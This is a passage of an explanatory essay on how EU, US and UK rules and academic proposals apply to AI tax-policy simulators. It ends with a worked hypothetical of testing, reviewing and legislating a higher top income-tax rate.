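An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 does little to fill the gap. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), its most significant change is to delay the duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 for systems on the list. One duty could apply to a finance ministry whatever its system's risk category. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires organisations that use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

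US guidance depends more on the effect of a decision. A 2025 OMB memorandum requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and to stop using any such system if they can't manage its risks. According to a law firm's summary, Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition probably wouldn't cover a Treasury official's use of a planner for ideas, because Congress makes the decision. If Congress let the Treasury adopt the planner's rates directly, the definition might apply, though lawyers could argue about whether a higher tax bill affects anyone's rights. If it did apply, the Treasury would have to report the planner individually under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence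 Reporting* (2025).

The 2025 memorandum covers executive departments, government corporations and independent regulators, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. It doesn't bind the Joint Committee on Taxation or the Congressional Budget Office, the bodies most likely to examine a learned tax, because they work for Congress. The memorandum on buying language models requires agencies to give staff a way to report outputs that break its principles. Such reports might expose a politically biased planner, but they wouldn't test whether its predictions are right.

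The UK comes closest to covering tax simulators, because it has guidance on government models as well as on algorithms. Under the Treasury's Aqua Book, departments should check that a model works as intended and suits its purpose, with more checks where a mistake would do more harm. These checks suit a tax simulator well, but the Aqua Book is guidance and gives taxpayers no right to enforce them.

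Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish details of their algorithmic tools, including the models and training data. The standard could plausibly cover a simulator that strongly influenced a Budget decision, but the department would only have to describe the tool, not show that it predicts behaviour. Departments were also slow to start publishing. *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024) reports that HMRC, the tax authority, had published nothing under the standard by 4 August 2024.

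### Adapting proposals for tax administration

Nathwani wrote his paper for the Tax Law Review Committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute. It concerns AI that makes discretionary decisions about individual taxpayers, such as the size of a penalty. He argues that the government's AI codes are too weak because taxpayers can't enforce them in court, and proposes legal safeguards that include a trial period:

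1. HMRC publishes an acceptable error range, the length of the trial and the share of cases that officers will check.
2. Officers decide that share of cases themselves, perhaps half, without relying on the AI's answers.
3. If the two sets of decisions differ too much, HMRC's commissioners choose whether to retrain the system, stop using it or carry on.
4. If the results are acceptable, officers check a smaller share for a second period, perhaps a quarter. Annual audits follow.

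The officers work independently because people who see a computer's answer tend to accept it. Independent work also suits tax design, but the sampling does not, because a new tax schedule is a single decision and no official knows the right answer. Economists could instead design a schedule for the same goal without seeing the planner's, and the legislature could compare the two. The published error range would apply to predictions of revenue and income. The option to continue after a failed trial is the weakest part of the scheme, and for a national tax it should require a vote.

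Nathwani also wants a law that expressly allows HMRC to use AI. In a 2024 case, *Marano*, a Court of Appeal judge said that a 2020 provision on HMRC's powers was not intended to authorise artificial intelligence. A ministry needs no such law to take advice from a simulator, because Parliament still enacts the rates, but it would need one to delegate decisions to the simulator. Nathwani accepts some secrecy about how HMRC rates taxpayers' risk, which makes sense when disclosure could help people evade detection, but there is much less reason to keep secret how a government chose its tax rates.

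In *Balancing innovation and integrity*, Guglyuvatyy (2025) instead recommends an independent, AI-powered system that would audit automated tax decisions, explain them and flag possible bias, while people would still make the final decisions. He cites an Australian audit that found that 74% of the tax office's AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. This is good evidence that internal rules aren't enough, but it doesn't show that a second AI system would do better.

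An auditor can check individual decisions against the law, but would have to check a proposed tax by comparing its predicted effects with evidence about how people behave. A separate team could build a second simulator from different data for this purpose. Guglyuvatyy concedes that the auditing system could make mistakes. In tax design, the bigger danger is that it makes the same mistake as the system it audits, so economists at the fiscal body should make the final assessment.

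In the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *An AI-Powered Automated Tax Code Must Uphold Core Principles* (2025), the tax lawyer Sofía Larrea comes closest to discussing continuous changes. She imagines a tax code that constantly adjusts itself to meet economic goals, and calls for approval by an independent authority before deployment, regular outside audits and public comment on the rules. All of these would suit a planner. She also wants taxpayers to be able to appeal, but a tribunal could normally decide only whether the system had applied a 50% rate correctly, not whether 50% was a sensible rate. Her proposal of strict liability for harm is also limited, because taxpayers would fund any compensation the government paid for a bad tax.

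### A new top rate, from simulator to review

In a hypothetical country, 100,000 top earners like those in the earlier examples make $1.2 million on average and pay 40% on income above $400,000. A planner in the finance ministry suggests raising that rate to 55%.

At this stage, the ministry is only exploring. Its analysts write down the planner's goal, repeat the training 20 times and get rates between 52% and 57%. They also find that the planner sets a high rate because simulated top earners hardly react to tax, an assumption they can test.

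The ministry then registers a back-test on an earlier rise in the top rate from 35% to 40%. Independent studies found that top earners' reported income fell by 2% to 4%, but the simulator predicts a fall of 0.8%, so it fails the test. The team finds that the simulated executives couldn't leave pay in a company, and adds that option. The repaired simulator must then pass a test on a different reform, a cut from 45% to 35%. It predicts a 6% rise in reported income, within the 4% to 9% that studies found. The team retrains the planner, whose recommended top rate is now 50%.

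The fiscal body tests three possible rates in an ordinary model, using a range of elasticities. The table gives the change in yearly revenue, in billions of dollars.

| New top rate | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +2.8 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| 50% | +5.3 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| 55% | +7.4 | +3.2 | −0.8 |

A 50% rate raises money in all three cases, while 55% loses money if top earners respond strongly. The choice between 45% and 50% also depends on values. At an elasticity of 0.5, the higher rate brings in another $1.1 billion but leaves top earners about $3.6 billion worse off. A legislator who would give up more than about 30 cents of public money to make a top earner a dollar better off should prefer 45%.

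Next, the ministry pays accountants to look for ways to avoid tax under the draft. One of them notices that business owners could borrow money from their own companies instead of taking a salary. If one top earner in ten borrowed $500,000 this way, the government would lose $2.5 billion in income tax and collect only $1.05 billion more in company tax, at a 21% rate. The net loss of $1.45 billion would cancel about half the gain expected at an elasticity of 0.5. The ministry adds a clause that taxes such loans as salary.

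The minister can now defend the increase without mentioning the simulator, because the increase raises money even if top earners respond strongly, and the draft closes the most obvious way to avoid it. Legislators amend the rate to 48%. The fiscal body redoes its estimate and expects between $2.4 billion a year, with an elasticity of 0.5, and $4.4 billion, with an elasticity of 0.25. The final law expires after six years and caps yearly increases at four points, so the rate goes to 44% and then 48%.

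Comparing revenue with a forecast would show very little about the policy's effect. The top bracket used to bring in $32 billion a year, so an 8% forecasting error, the Congressional Budget Office's average for individual income taxes, would be about $2.6 billion. That is more than the lower estimate of the gain. The fiscal body therefore compares top earners' incomes with those of people just below the bracket. It waits for three years of tax returns at the full rate, because many executives will have taken bonuses early to avoid the increases.

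Under the reversal rule, the rate returns to 40% if the fiscal body then estimates that the increase raises less than $1 billion a year, unless the legislature votes to keep it. Top earners could try to trigger the reversal by delaying income. If the true gain is $2.4 billion, delaying about 2.6% of their combined income could push the estimate below $1 billion. Most have little reason to do this unless they expect others to join in, but the fiscal body still checks company accounts for unpaid bonuses. If the increase passes this review, it continues until the end of the sixth year, when the rate returns to 40% unless the legislature renews the increase.
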